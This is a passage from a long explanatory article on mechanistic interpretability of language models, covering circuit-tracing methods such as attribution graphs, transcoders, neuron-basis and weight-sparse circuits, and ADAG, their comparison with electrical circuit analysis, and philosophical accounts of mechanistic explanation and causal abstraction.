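An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for the softmax and chose components and directions separately. Its circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small averaged 205 nodes and 639 edges, compared with 85 nodes and 154 edges for ACC++. In Gemma 2, the number of edges fell from about 7,100 to 215.

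Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal. Another language model then judged how well each description fitted texts in which the signal was strong, compared with random texts. The fit was significantly better for the strong-signal texts for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2, the largest of the three models. A description can pass this test and still be poor, because the test only separates a real pattern from noise.

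The signals showed that GPT-2 small finds the answer differently depending on the order of the names, a difference that Wang and colleagues' single circuit for this task had hidden. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second. Several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. If the correct name comes first, the mark does not help, and the same name mover relies on more general signals about repeated structure. A list of the heads in each circuit would not show this difference, because the same head can appear in both. Pythia-160M's circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

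ACC++ has the opposite weakness to the attribution graphs of early 2025. It explains why heads attend where they do, but if the signal came from an MLP layer, it doesn't trace what made the layer produce it.

### Error nodes and silent features

An error node is a constant, so it has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and any chain of causes traced back to it ends there.

Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found that heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features at "1945", but they could not work out how the model had identified that answer as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases errors are too prevalent for anyone to trace the important circuits.

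Better transcoders should reduce the problem, but training them to imitate the model more closely doesn't always help. The joint report describes extra training that reduced the divergence between the predictions of GPT-2 and its replacement model from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt, still fell from 0.72 to 0.71. Adding a linear shortcut to each transcoder reduced its reconstruction error but generally lowered the replacement score too. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had more success changing the procedure. They recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the surplus.

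An attribution graph built with a perfect transcoder would still leave out causes that work by keeping a feature off. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off.

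Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +5 by default and −7 from the features for a familiar name. Its total is −2, so its activation is 0. An attribution graph includes only active features, so it omits this one, along with the +5 and the −7. The graph might show only that "Jordan" and "sport" led to "basketball". But without the −7, the feature would have an activation of 5 and could make the model decline to answer.

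Researchers can calculate the edges into an inactive feature just as they do for an active one. But nearly all of a transcoder's millions of features are inactive at any one token, and the graph doesn't show which of them would have mattered. Researchers can find the mechanism by comparing the graph with one for an unfamiliar name, where the "can't answer" feature is active, but they must already suspect what is missing to choose that comparison. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe finding such suppression as an open problem for the method.

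### Tracing without transcoders

A transcoder can produce the same output as the original layer by a different method. The graphs of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku contained lookup features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9. The joint report cites evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry.

The last digit of a sum can be found by adding angles. If the ten digits are placed around a circle at intervals of 36 degrees, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5, and 5 is the last digit of 15. The same rule works for all hundred pairs of digits. But a transcoder has to describe the calculation with only a few active features at a time, which favours a separate feature for each pair or small group of pairs. Lindsey, Ameisen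 and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in this way. The lookup table may therefore come partly from the transcoder, even though interventions on the transcoder's features changed the model's answers as expected.

Goodfire's graphs for the Greater-Than task raised a similar doubt. They contained many features that respond only to a narrow range of years, and they differed somewhat from the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by patching. Goodfire's researchers think the narrowness probably comes from how transcoders learn.

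One way to avoid these doubts is to trace the network's own neurons. Researchers had mostly rejected neurons as nodes because many of them have several meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the numbers that an MLP layer writes to the stream, each of which mixes the outputs of many neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made circuits in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 about 100 times smaller.

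The researchers, from Transluce and Stanford University, closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features by changing how they estimated each neuron's effect. Their method holds the attention weights and scale factors fixed, as an attribution graph does, and also treats each neuron's nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier. For example, if a neuron turns a total input of 4 into an activation of 3, the method multiplies by 0.75 for that prompt. A single backward pass then gives every neuron's contribution to the output.

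Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, using prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". The model kept almost all of this behaviour when they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, and lost almost all of it when they removed those 200. They ran these tests on the original model without a transcoder, so there were no error nodes.

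These circuits still don't explain attention, and a neuron that matters for verbs may also respond to something unrelated. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task with few possible answers. The result removes one reason for using transcoders, the belief that circuits of neurons must be far larger, but it doesn't make each neuron easy to interpret.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

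For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given accuracy, and replaced everything outside it with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. One circuit decides whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark, and has only 12 nodes and 9 edges:

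1. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to attend and the second to decide what to copy.
4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Unlike an attribution graph, this diagram explains both where the head attends and what information it moves. Every edge is one of the model's own weights.

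Gao and colleagues tested a prediction based on a circuit for closing lists. The model must choose between "]" for a simple list and "]]" for a list inside another list. According to the circuit, the model averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far instead of counting the opening brackets. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one among 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did fail to close such lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This result supports the explanation more strongly than an ablation score would, because it confirms a prediction about inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

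Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They spent about a day on each circuit they explained by hand, and chose three tasks that looked simple. To explain an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. They call those results preliminary, and the sparse model is itself a replacement that might compute things differently from the dense one.

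Later work on sparse models has had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which was not true of a dense model. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) report in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that when Drori repeated the sparse training, some of the small, readable circuits were unfaithful to what the model computed.

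### Grouping and labelling by machine

Whatever kind of node a graph uses, someone has to decide what each node means and which nodes belong together. For the 2025 graphs, researchers did this by reading examples of text. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both steps for circuits made of neurons.

ADAG gives each neuron two profiles. One records how much of the neuron's activation came from each token of the prompt, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate output. ADAG groups neurons only if both profiles are similar. To combine the two similarities, it sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either number is low. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the output get a score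 of zero, so the method tends to keep them apart.

A language model then proposes descriptions for each group. ADAG tests each description by having a language model predict the group's profile from it alone, and keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the real profile.

Arora and colleagues compared this with a human expert on eight groups that people had already picked out for the Dallas prompt.

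| Descriptions of | Human expert, average correlation | ADAG, average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| How the group affects the output | 0.65 | 0.81 |

ADAG could choose the best of 20 attempts for each group. The score also measures how useful a description is to a language model, so it may favour descriptions that a language model wrote. The comparison used only one expert and one prompt, so it shows that automatic labels can be competitive, but not that they are generally better.

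ADAG recovered much of the expected circuit in Llama 3.1 when run from start to finish on questions about state capitals. Before any group was switched off, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas". ADAG also found a group that lowered the scores of southern capitals, and switching it off raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

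A second test used a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about medication. In the prompt, the user complained about earlier "ridiculous" advice. Another language model classified 28% of the answers as harmful. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Switching off the "pills" neurons also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to about 20%, so it affected more than safety. Still, nobody had mapped this circuit beforehand, so ADAG found groups that people had not already described.

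People still choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals and 20 for the medical prompt. Choosing fewer groups forces neurons with different roles into the same group.

### From one prompt to the whole model

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Researchers would like to get a general account from the virtual weights, which are the same for every prompt, but interference makes these weights difficult to interpret.

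In the earlier example of a two-number stream, a neuron that writes (1, 2) has a virtual weight of 1 to a neuron that reads with (3, −1). An unrelated neuron that writes (2, 1) has a virtual weight of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 to the same reading neuron, five times as large, even if the two are never active together. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it has no effect on the model's behaviour or makes its predictions worse.

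When the unrelated neuron is inactive, its edge in an attribution graph is 5 × 0 = 0, so the edge disappears. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was the main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

Olah, Turner and Conerly trained small networks to pass 100 features through a stream of 20 numbers. In two such networks trained from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. The researchers ask readers to treat these results as very preliminary.

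Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a real, though tiny, language model. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a stream of 256 numbers. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all. They judged these weights by two measures:

- *Effectiveness* is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without the weight, averaged over many texts.
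- *Helpfulness* is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight. A negative value means that the weight does harm.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight rarely affects the output, because other paths outweigh it, but when it does, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective ones from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size put "E" second.

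Large weights were sometimes informative. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. But across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide than size because the most effective weights were all helpful, though weights of intermediate effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones.

Summing weights along a single path could also mislead. One feature was active at line breaks, but its largest positive weights came directly from positions in the text. Positions also influenced it through attention, which almost cancelled their direct effect. The important weights were the strongly negative direct ones from other kinds of blank space, which let the signal from attention activate the feature only at a line break.

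Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01, so the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on a typical prediction. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1, but that still left about 50 million of the 331 million weights, far more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. A better way of choosing the weights would not help much, because almost half of a random sample were helpful on average.

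They conclude that filtering won't be enough, and that a readable description of the whole model probably needs units other than tokens and transcoder features. Measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much computation even in this model, and neither measure is practical for the largest models.

It is less clear how far developers have taken attribution graphs themselves. The detailed case studies of 2025 examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and the joint report described work on larger open models as still in progress. In 2026, ADAG's researchers repeated their analyses on Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters. These publications don't report graphs of the leading models of 2026 or indicate whether developers have made any.

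## How far circuit tracing resembles electrical circuit analysis

Once the attention weights are frozen, an attribution graph is close to a kind of network that engineers have long known how to analyse, in which each connection runs one way with a definite strength and contributions add up. Ameisen and colleagues say their local replacement model allows "classic circuit analysis", but they appear to mean studying the weights between neurons, not applying Kirchhoff's laws.

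Other researchers have explicitly drawn parts of the electrical comparison. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) likens a rule for dividing up a network's output to Kirchhoff's current law. *Diagrammatic Derivation of Gradient Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Wan and Beaufays, 1996) derives backpropagation by reversing a network's signal-flow graph. The table rows marked "equations" rest only on comparing the formulas.

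| Electrical analysis | Circuit tracing | Is the mathematics the same? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating point | Activations on one prompt | Similar. Engineers study small changes from this state, and a graph explains the state itself | Equations |
| Tangent to a component's curve | Frozen attention weights and scale factors | No. Freezing ignores part of the slope | Equations |
| Each source's share of a voltage | Edges into a node | Yes, after freezing | Equations |
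| Kirchhoff's current law | Rules that make contributions add up | Similar. Researchers impose the rule by definition | Montavon and colleagues |
| Path gains in a signal-flow graph | Influence matrix | The same series, applied to numbers without signs | Equations |
| Adjoint network | Backward pass | Yes | Wan and Beaufays, among others |

### Freezing and taking a slope

The tangent to the diode's curve at 1 mA gave a resistance of 25 Ω. If the diode carries that current at 0.6 V, dividing the voltage by the current instead gives 600 Ω. A 600 Ω resistor in the diode's place would also carry 1 mA at 0.6 V, so it accounts for the whole current, but it poorly predicts how the current changes with voltage. An extra 1 mV adds 0.04 mA through the diode and only 0.0017 mA through the resistor.

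Freezing is like using the 600 Ω resistor. A transformer's scale factors show why researchers accept the drawback. Suppose the stream holds the numbers 3 and 4, and the model divides both by the length of this vector, 5, so the first becomes 0.6. With the 5 frozen, the first number has a slope of 1/5, and 3 × 1/5 accounts for the whole 0.6. The true slopes are 0.128 for the first number and −0.096 for the second, since raising either one also raises the length. Multiplying them by 3 and 4 gives +0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero, so the true slopes account for none of the 0.6, even though they predict small changes correctly. The drawback of freezing is that it predicts changes incorrectly. If the 3 rises to 3.1, the frozen slope predicts 0.620, but the model computes 0.613.

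Montavon and colleagues draw a similar distinction for image classifiers. A method based on slopes finds what would raise or lower an image's score as a car, while a decomposition of the output finds what produced the score. They also show that the conflict disappears in a ReLU network without added constants, where multiplying each input by its slope gives contributions that sum exactly to the output. A ReLU neuron that is on passes its total through unchanged, so the ratio of output to input and the slope are both 1. Attention and rescaling lack this property, so for them a researcher must choose between explaining the value and predicting a change.

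### Contributions that must add up

The rule that Montavon and colleagues compared to Kirchhoff's law belongs to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that explains a classifier's output by dividing it among the pixels. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ divides it among the neurons j that feed it:

Σ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ, summed over all j

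Each neuron adds up the shares it receives from the layer above, so the total stays the same from the output back to the pixels. Likewise, the current injected at one end of an electrical circuit equals the total current that comes out at the other ends, because the current law holds at every junction.

But the current law doesn't determine how a current divides at a junction. Ohm's law does that, and LRP has nothing equivalent, so researchers choose a rule. One family of rules in the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives each input a share proportional to

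aⱼ (wⱼₖ + γ wⱼₖ⁺)

where aⱼ is the input's activation, wⱼₖ is its weight, and wⱼₖ⁺ is the same weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The researcher chooses γ. Take the neuron with weights 2 and −4, inputs 3 and 1, and an output of 2. With γ = 0, the inputs receive +6 and −4, the same numbers that an attribution graph would show. With γ = 1, the positive weight counts double, and they receive +3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, so conservation can't decide between them.

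Even the total is conserved only under certain conditions. If the neuron also added a constant of 1, its output would be 3, but with γ = 0 the inputs would still receive +6 and −4, which sum to 2, leaving 1 unassigned to any input. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which applies LRP to networks that process text, therefore describes conservation as exact except for the amount absorbed by such constants and a stabilising term.

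The 2020 review also tested integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a path from a reference image to the real one. Its scores also add up to the output, but they give a different explanation. The tests removed pixels in the order each method ranked them and measured the classifier's score. In one picture of a dog, removing the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest eliminated most of the score, although the dog still looked almost intact. The method had found the pixels to which the classifier was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern the classifier had recognised. LRP did not have this problem in these tests.

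### The conservation check in DifFRACT

*DifFRACT*, which traces features in a model that generates images, includes a similar sum for attribution graphs. If h is the pre-activation of the feature that a graph explains, and b collects all the constants that don't depend on the input, then

h − b = Σ (edges into the feature)

The researchers measured how far their graphs departed from this equation. They discard very small edges, so the two sides differ slightly, and pruning usually increases the difference.

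An engineer can use Kirchhoff's law to catch a mistake in a schematic. If 5 mA flows into a junction and the known branches carry away only 3 mA, the schematic is missing a branch. The sum in *DifFRACT* can reveal discarded edges or a bug in the code, but it can't reveal a bad transcoder, because an error node accounts for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

The researchers therefore ran a separate test on the original model. For each graph, they took 30 influential features, removed them one at a time, and recorded how much each removal changed the pre-activations of the other 29. They then compared these 870 changes with the influences in the graph. The same test in the local replacement model would have been pointless, since the graph came from that model.

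| | 51 graphs of image features | 35 graphs of text features |
|---|---|---|
| Median mismatch in the sum, before pruning | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Median mismatch in the sum, after pruning | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Average share of h − b from features | 46% | 84% |
| Average share of h − b from error nodes | 30% | 3.5% |
| Median rank correlation with the ablations | 0.69 | 0.56 |

(The error nodes here include features that the researchers found but did not trace further.)

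The graphs of text features look better in every row except the last. Their sums balance more closely and they attribute less to error nodes, but they rank the effects of ablation less accurately. Most of this difference in ranking accuracy comes from weak and moderate effects. The linear correlation, which depends mainly on the strongest effects, was about the same for both groups (medians of 0.78 and 0.76). A graph whose sums balance well can therefore still predict the effects of changing the model only moderately well, and only the ablations could have shown this.

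### Running a network backwards

The match with the adjoint network is much closer. Wan and Beaufays also set out their method in *A Diagrammatic Approach to Gradient Derivations for Neural Networks*. In outline, one takes the diagram of a network and makes these changes:

1. Reverse every arrow, so that the outputs become inputs.
2. Where signals added together, let one signal branch, and where a signal branched, add.
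3. Replace each function with its slope at the value it had when the network ran forwards.
4. If the network uses delayed signals, replace each delay with an equal advance in time.

The reversed network is linear even when the original was not. In the chain of two neurons from the beginning, the inputs 3 and 1 have weights 2 and −4 into the first neuron, which feeds the second neuron with a weight of 3. Sending 1 backward from the output gives the first neuron 3, and it passes 2 × 3 = 6 to the first input and −4 × 3 = −12 to the second. These are the slopes of the output with respect to each input, and multiplying them by the inputs gives contributions of +18 and −12, as before. When the inputs are 3 and 2, the first neuron's slope is 0, so both inputs receive 0.

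Director and Rohrer had done the same with electrical networks in 1969, and several writers have noticed the connection. Krawczak derived the backpropagation equations from Tellegen's theorem, which Director and Rohrer had also used, and called the reversed networks "adjoint neural networks". The lecture slides *Paper Review* liken a step in Wan and Beaufays's proof to a reciprocity theorem that Tellegen published in 1952.

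*Backpropagation is the Adjoint Method* (2025) describes backpropagation as a special case that is easy to compute. Every line of a program sets one quantity equal to a function of earlier ones, so the equations form a triangular system and can be solved one after another. The voltages in a resistor circuit generally depend on each other, so an engineer has to solve for them together. A resistor network is also its own adjoint, apart from the sources, because resistors conduct equally well in both directions. But a neural network's connections run one way, so its adjoint is a separate network.

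A backward pass saves computation in both fields. In the 2020 review's timings on one image classifier, LRP produced 204 explanations a second, using a single backward pass for each. Covering one patch of the image at a time, which requires a new forward run for each patch, produced 2.4 a second. In both fields, each backward pass serves only one target. *DifFRACT* needs a pass for every feature it traces further, and a graph that reaches its limit of 1,000 passes takes about 40 minutes on one processor.

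The influence matrix corresponds only approximately to Mason's path gains. The gains have signs that show whether the output goes up or down, and influence scores discard those signs. One could recover a signed total by multiplying the virtual weights along each path and adding the products, as long as the same features stayed active.

### Copies instead of currents

Connecting an instrument to the junction with two sources lowered the voltage there from 4.67 V to 3.5 V, but an activation stays the same when a researcher prints it or another part of the network reads it. A feature with an activation of 4 supplies 4 to every part that reads it, whether there are two or two thousand. Virtual weights depend on this. Multiplying what one part writes by what another reads gives the right connection because the second part doesn't change the first part's output by reading it.

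The closest thing to loading in a transformer is that adding one source can weaken the others. A head that attends equally to three positions gives each a weight of 1/3. If a fourth position gets the same score, all four weights become 1/4, so the original three contribute less. Similarly, a large addition to the residual stream shrinks everything else in it when the model rescales the stream. An attribution graph can't show either effect because it holds the attention weights and scale factors fixed.

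Copying also means that the network has no conserved quantity like charge. Suppose the feature with an activation of 4 has virtual weights of 0.35, 1 and −2 to three later features. Its outgoing edges are then 1.4, 4 and −8, and their sum has no fixed relation to the sum of its incoming edges. Only the edges into a node have to add up to a set value. The graph therefore doesn't carry a fixed amount of "Dallas" that divides at each junction.

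A forward pass has no feedback loops either, so instability and oscillation don't arise within it. When a language model writes an answer, each new token becomes part of the next input, but an attribution graph covers only one token's pass. Wan and Beaufays's method can handle loops that run through time. An attribution graph of a whole answer would have to connect the passes in a similar way.

Finally, an engineer knows the components before starting the analysis, and can measure a resistor's behaviour outside the circuit. In circuit tracing, researchers find a graph's features by training a transcoder, and changing the transcoder's size or sparsity penalty may give them different features.

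### Two meanings of superposition

Engineers and interpretability researchers use the word "superposition" for unrelated ideas. Engineers use the superposition theorem to add up the separate effects of several sources, while feature superposition is a way of storing more features than there are neurons.

The superposition theorem lets an engineer calculate exactly how much each source contributes to a voltage, whereas feature superposition makes it harder to tell what caused an activation. In the earlier example, two dogs gave the same activations as a car.

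The engineer's theorem applies to the edges into a node of an attribution graph, but it need not apply to experiments on the original model. *DifFRACT* describes a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses features for cats. The researchers tried to turn dogs into cats in 36 generated images. Reversing this feature alone produced no cats, and suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in one image. Doing both, at lower strengths, produced cats in 13 images (36.1%). The comparison is imperfect because the strengths differed. An image also either contains a cat or doesn't, so two changes whose effects add up inside the model might produce a cat only when combined. Still, adding the effects of the two separate experiments would have given the wrong prediction, as it did for two large signals in a diode.

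### Reading an edge

Suppose an edge of 1.4 runs from the feature at "Dallas", which has an activation of 4, to a later feature with a pre-activation of 3.0. By the mathematics used for electrical circuits, 1.4 of the 3.0 came directly from the "Dallas" feature on this prompt, given the attention weights as they were. Other features that take input from the "Dallas" feature don't affect this figure. If its activation were 2 and the frozen quantities stayed the same, the edge would be 0.7.

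Removing the feature from the real model may not leave 1.6, because the heads may attend elsewhere, the stream's scale may change, and features between the two may respond. The edge can also differ from 1.4 on another prompt, just as a diode's slope can differ at another current. All the edges add up to 3.0, but this is not evidence that the transcoder found the parts the model uses.

An engineer with a trusted schematic can often predict the effect of removing a component by solving the circuit again. An attribution graph leaves out some of the ways the original model would react to such a change, so a researcher has to run the experiment on the model itself.

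## What a mechanistic explanation must contain

Even when an experiment on the real model matches an attribution graph's prediction, it may still be unclear whether the graph explains the model's answer. Researchers in this field say they want mechanistic explanations, but they don't all mean the same thing by "mechanistic".

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the strictest, research is mechanistic if it finds the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations. A looser technical use covers any study of a model's activations or weights. Some people apply the word only to the work of one community, which grew out of AI safety and Olah's circuits essays, and others apply it to all interpretability research. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit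 analysis from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. These maps highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output.

Some researchers want an even stricter standard, a complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads alone would not meet it. The explanation would also have to show how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting "B". Most attribution graphs would not meet the standard either, because their causal chains stop at error nodes.

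Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that a mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself rather than the larger product built around it, refer to things that are really in the network, show step by step how causes produce the output, and be falsifiable. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. The indirect-object circuit's 87% score measured this kind. An explanation is explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 describes a method that gives the right output, but the researchers did not find its steps in the model.

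### Parts and what they do

The demand for a step-by-step causal account has a longer history in the philosophy of biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do, such as binding, rotating or repelling.

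Hodgkin and Huxley's equations describe how a neuron's sodium conductance changes with voltage, but not what makes it change. Machamer and colleagues describe the missing steps in one of their examples. A rise in voltage repels positive charges on a spiral section of the protein that forms the sodium channel. The spiral rotates and opens a pore, and another section of the protein folds into the pore. The charges on that section let sodium through more readily than other ions, and sodium flows into the cell.

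In a diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow that nobody can explain is a gap in the explanation. Every explanation has to stop at some level. Neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions and don't go down to quantum physics. The arrows of an attribution graph stand for multiplication and addition, which need no further explanation. The gaps in the graph are the things it holds constant, such as the attention weights.

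Machamer and colleagues distinguish how abstract a description is from how widely it applies. The scheme "DNA makes RNA, and RNA makes protein" holds for nearly all life. "RNA makes protein" is just as abstract, but it holds only for some viruses. Merging the nodes of an attribution graph into a few supernodes likewise makes the diagram more abstract without showing that it applies to any other prompt.

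### Which parts belong to the mechanism

A brain or a network contains many parts that have nothing to do with a given behaviour. To decide which ones do, philosophers often start from James Woodward's 2003 account of causes. On this account, X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X in a way that affects Y only through X. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Explaining an event therefore means knowing what would have happened if its causes had been different.

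Carl Craver extended this idea to parts and wholes in 2007, with a test he called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. For example, a roundworm backs away when something touches its head. A neuron passes the test if destroying it prevents the worm from backing away, and if it fires whenever the worm backs away after a touch.

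Critics, including Baumgartner and Gebharter, objected that the second half of the test makes no sense. The neuron's firing is part of the worm's reversal, and a whole can't cause its own parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that experimenters do not intervene on the reversal itself. They intervene on what starts it, the touch. The revised test combines three experiments:

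- Suppress the part, touch the worm, and see whether it still reverses.
- Stimulate the part without a touch, and see whether the worm reverses.
- Touch the worm, and see whether the part becomes active as the worm reverses.

Together, the results can show that the part lies causally between the touch and the reversal. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini deny that this revision does what its proponents claim. The dispute matters less for neural networks, because a prompt is clearly separate from the features it activates and researchers can change it freely.

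A more important revised condition is that the part's activity in the suppression and stimulation experiments must be of the same kind as its activity when the behaviour occurs naturally, and the two ranges of activity must overlap. For example, brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the touch neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, which brushing never does, so we learn nothing from its death about how worms respond to touch.

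Many experiments on attribution graphs break this rule, including the one that set a feature to −5 times its usual activation. These experiments show that the model responds to a large change along a feature's direction, but they are weaker evidence of what the feature does at its usual activation.

Craver offered his test as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. If a part responds during the behaviour but suppressing it makes no difference, the test doesn't settle whether the part belongs to the mechanism. Suppressing the name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, made little difference because backup heads replaced almost all of their contribution.

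### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

A model can predict a system's behaviour without explaining it. *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) argues that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations. The local replacement model used in circuit tracing matches the original network's outputs by construction, so the match does not show that its parts correspond to parts of the network's mechanism.

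The mapping also needs a level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) described three levels for any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and which steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical device. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know practically everything about a neural network's implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. They don't know the algorithm, and the same computation can be done by different algorithms. Addition, for example, can be done by carrying the 1 or by combining an approximate sum with an exact last digit.

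### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes the mapping precise. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat both the network and a proposed algorithm as causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule for calculating every variable from the others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program or algorithm can take this form. Researchers then align the two by choosing a part of the network for each variable of the algorithm, along with a rule τ for translating that part's values. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

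τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after the matching intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that the researchers allow. In other words, they can change the network and then translate the result, or make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and get the same answer.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces causal abstraction with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first calculates s = x + y and then s + z. A network that added y and z first would give the same sums, so correct sums can't confirm this hypothesis. The paper tests it with an interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to the value it had on another input, as activation patching does.

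The algorithm calculates s = 3 for the inputs (1, 2, 3) and s = 14 for (5, 9, 4). Using s = 14 in the calculation for (1, 2, 3) gives 14 + 3 = 17. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 17 for (1, 2, 3) when the part aligned with s takes its value from (5, 9, 4). The following networks, invented for illustration, each have two hidden neurons, p and q, and add correctly.

| Network | p | q | Output | Part aligned with s | Output after the swap |
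|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | z | p + q | p | 17 |
| B | x | y + z | p + q | p | 10 |
| C | 2(x + y) + 3z | (x + y) + 2z | p − q | p | 31 |
| C | 2(x + y) + 3z | (x + y) + 2z | p − q | 2p − 3q | 17 |

Network A passes the test and network B fails it, although both produce the same sums. In network C, the combination 2p − 3q holds x + y, but neither neuron does on its own. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to such variables because networks often spread features across overlapping sets of neurons.

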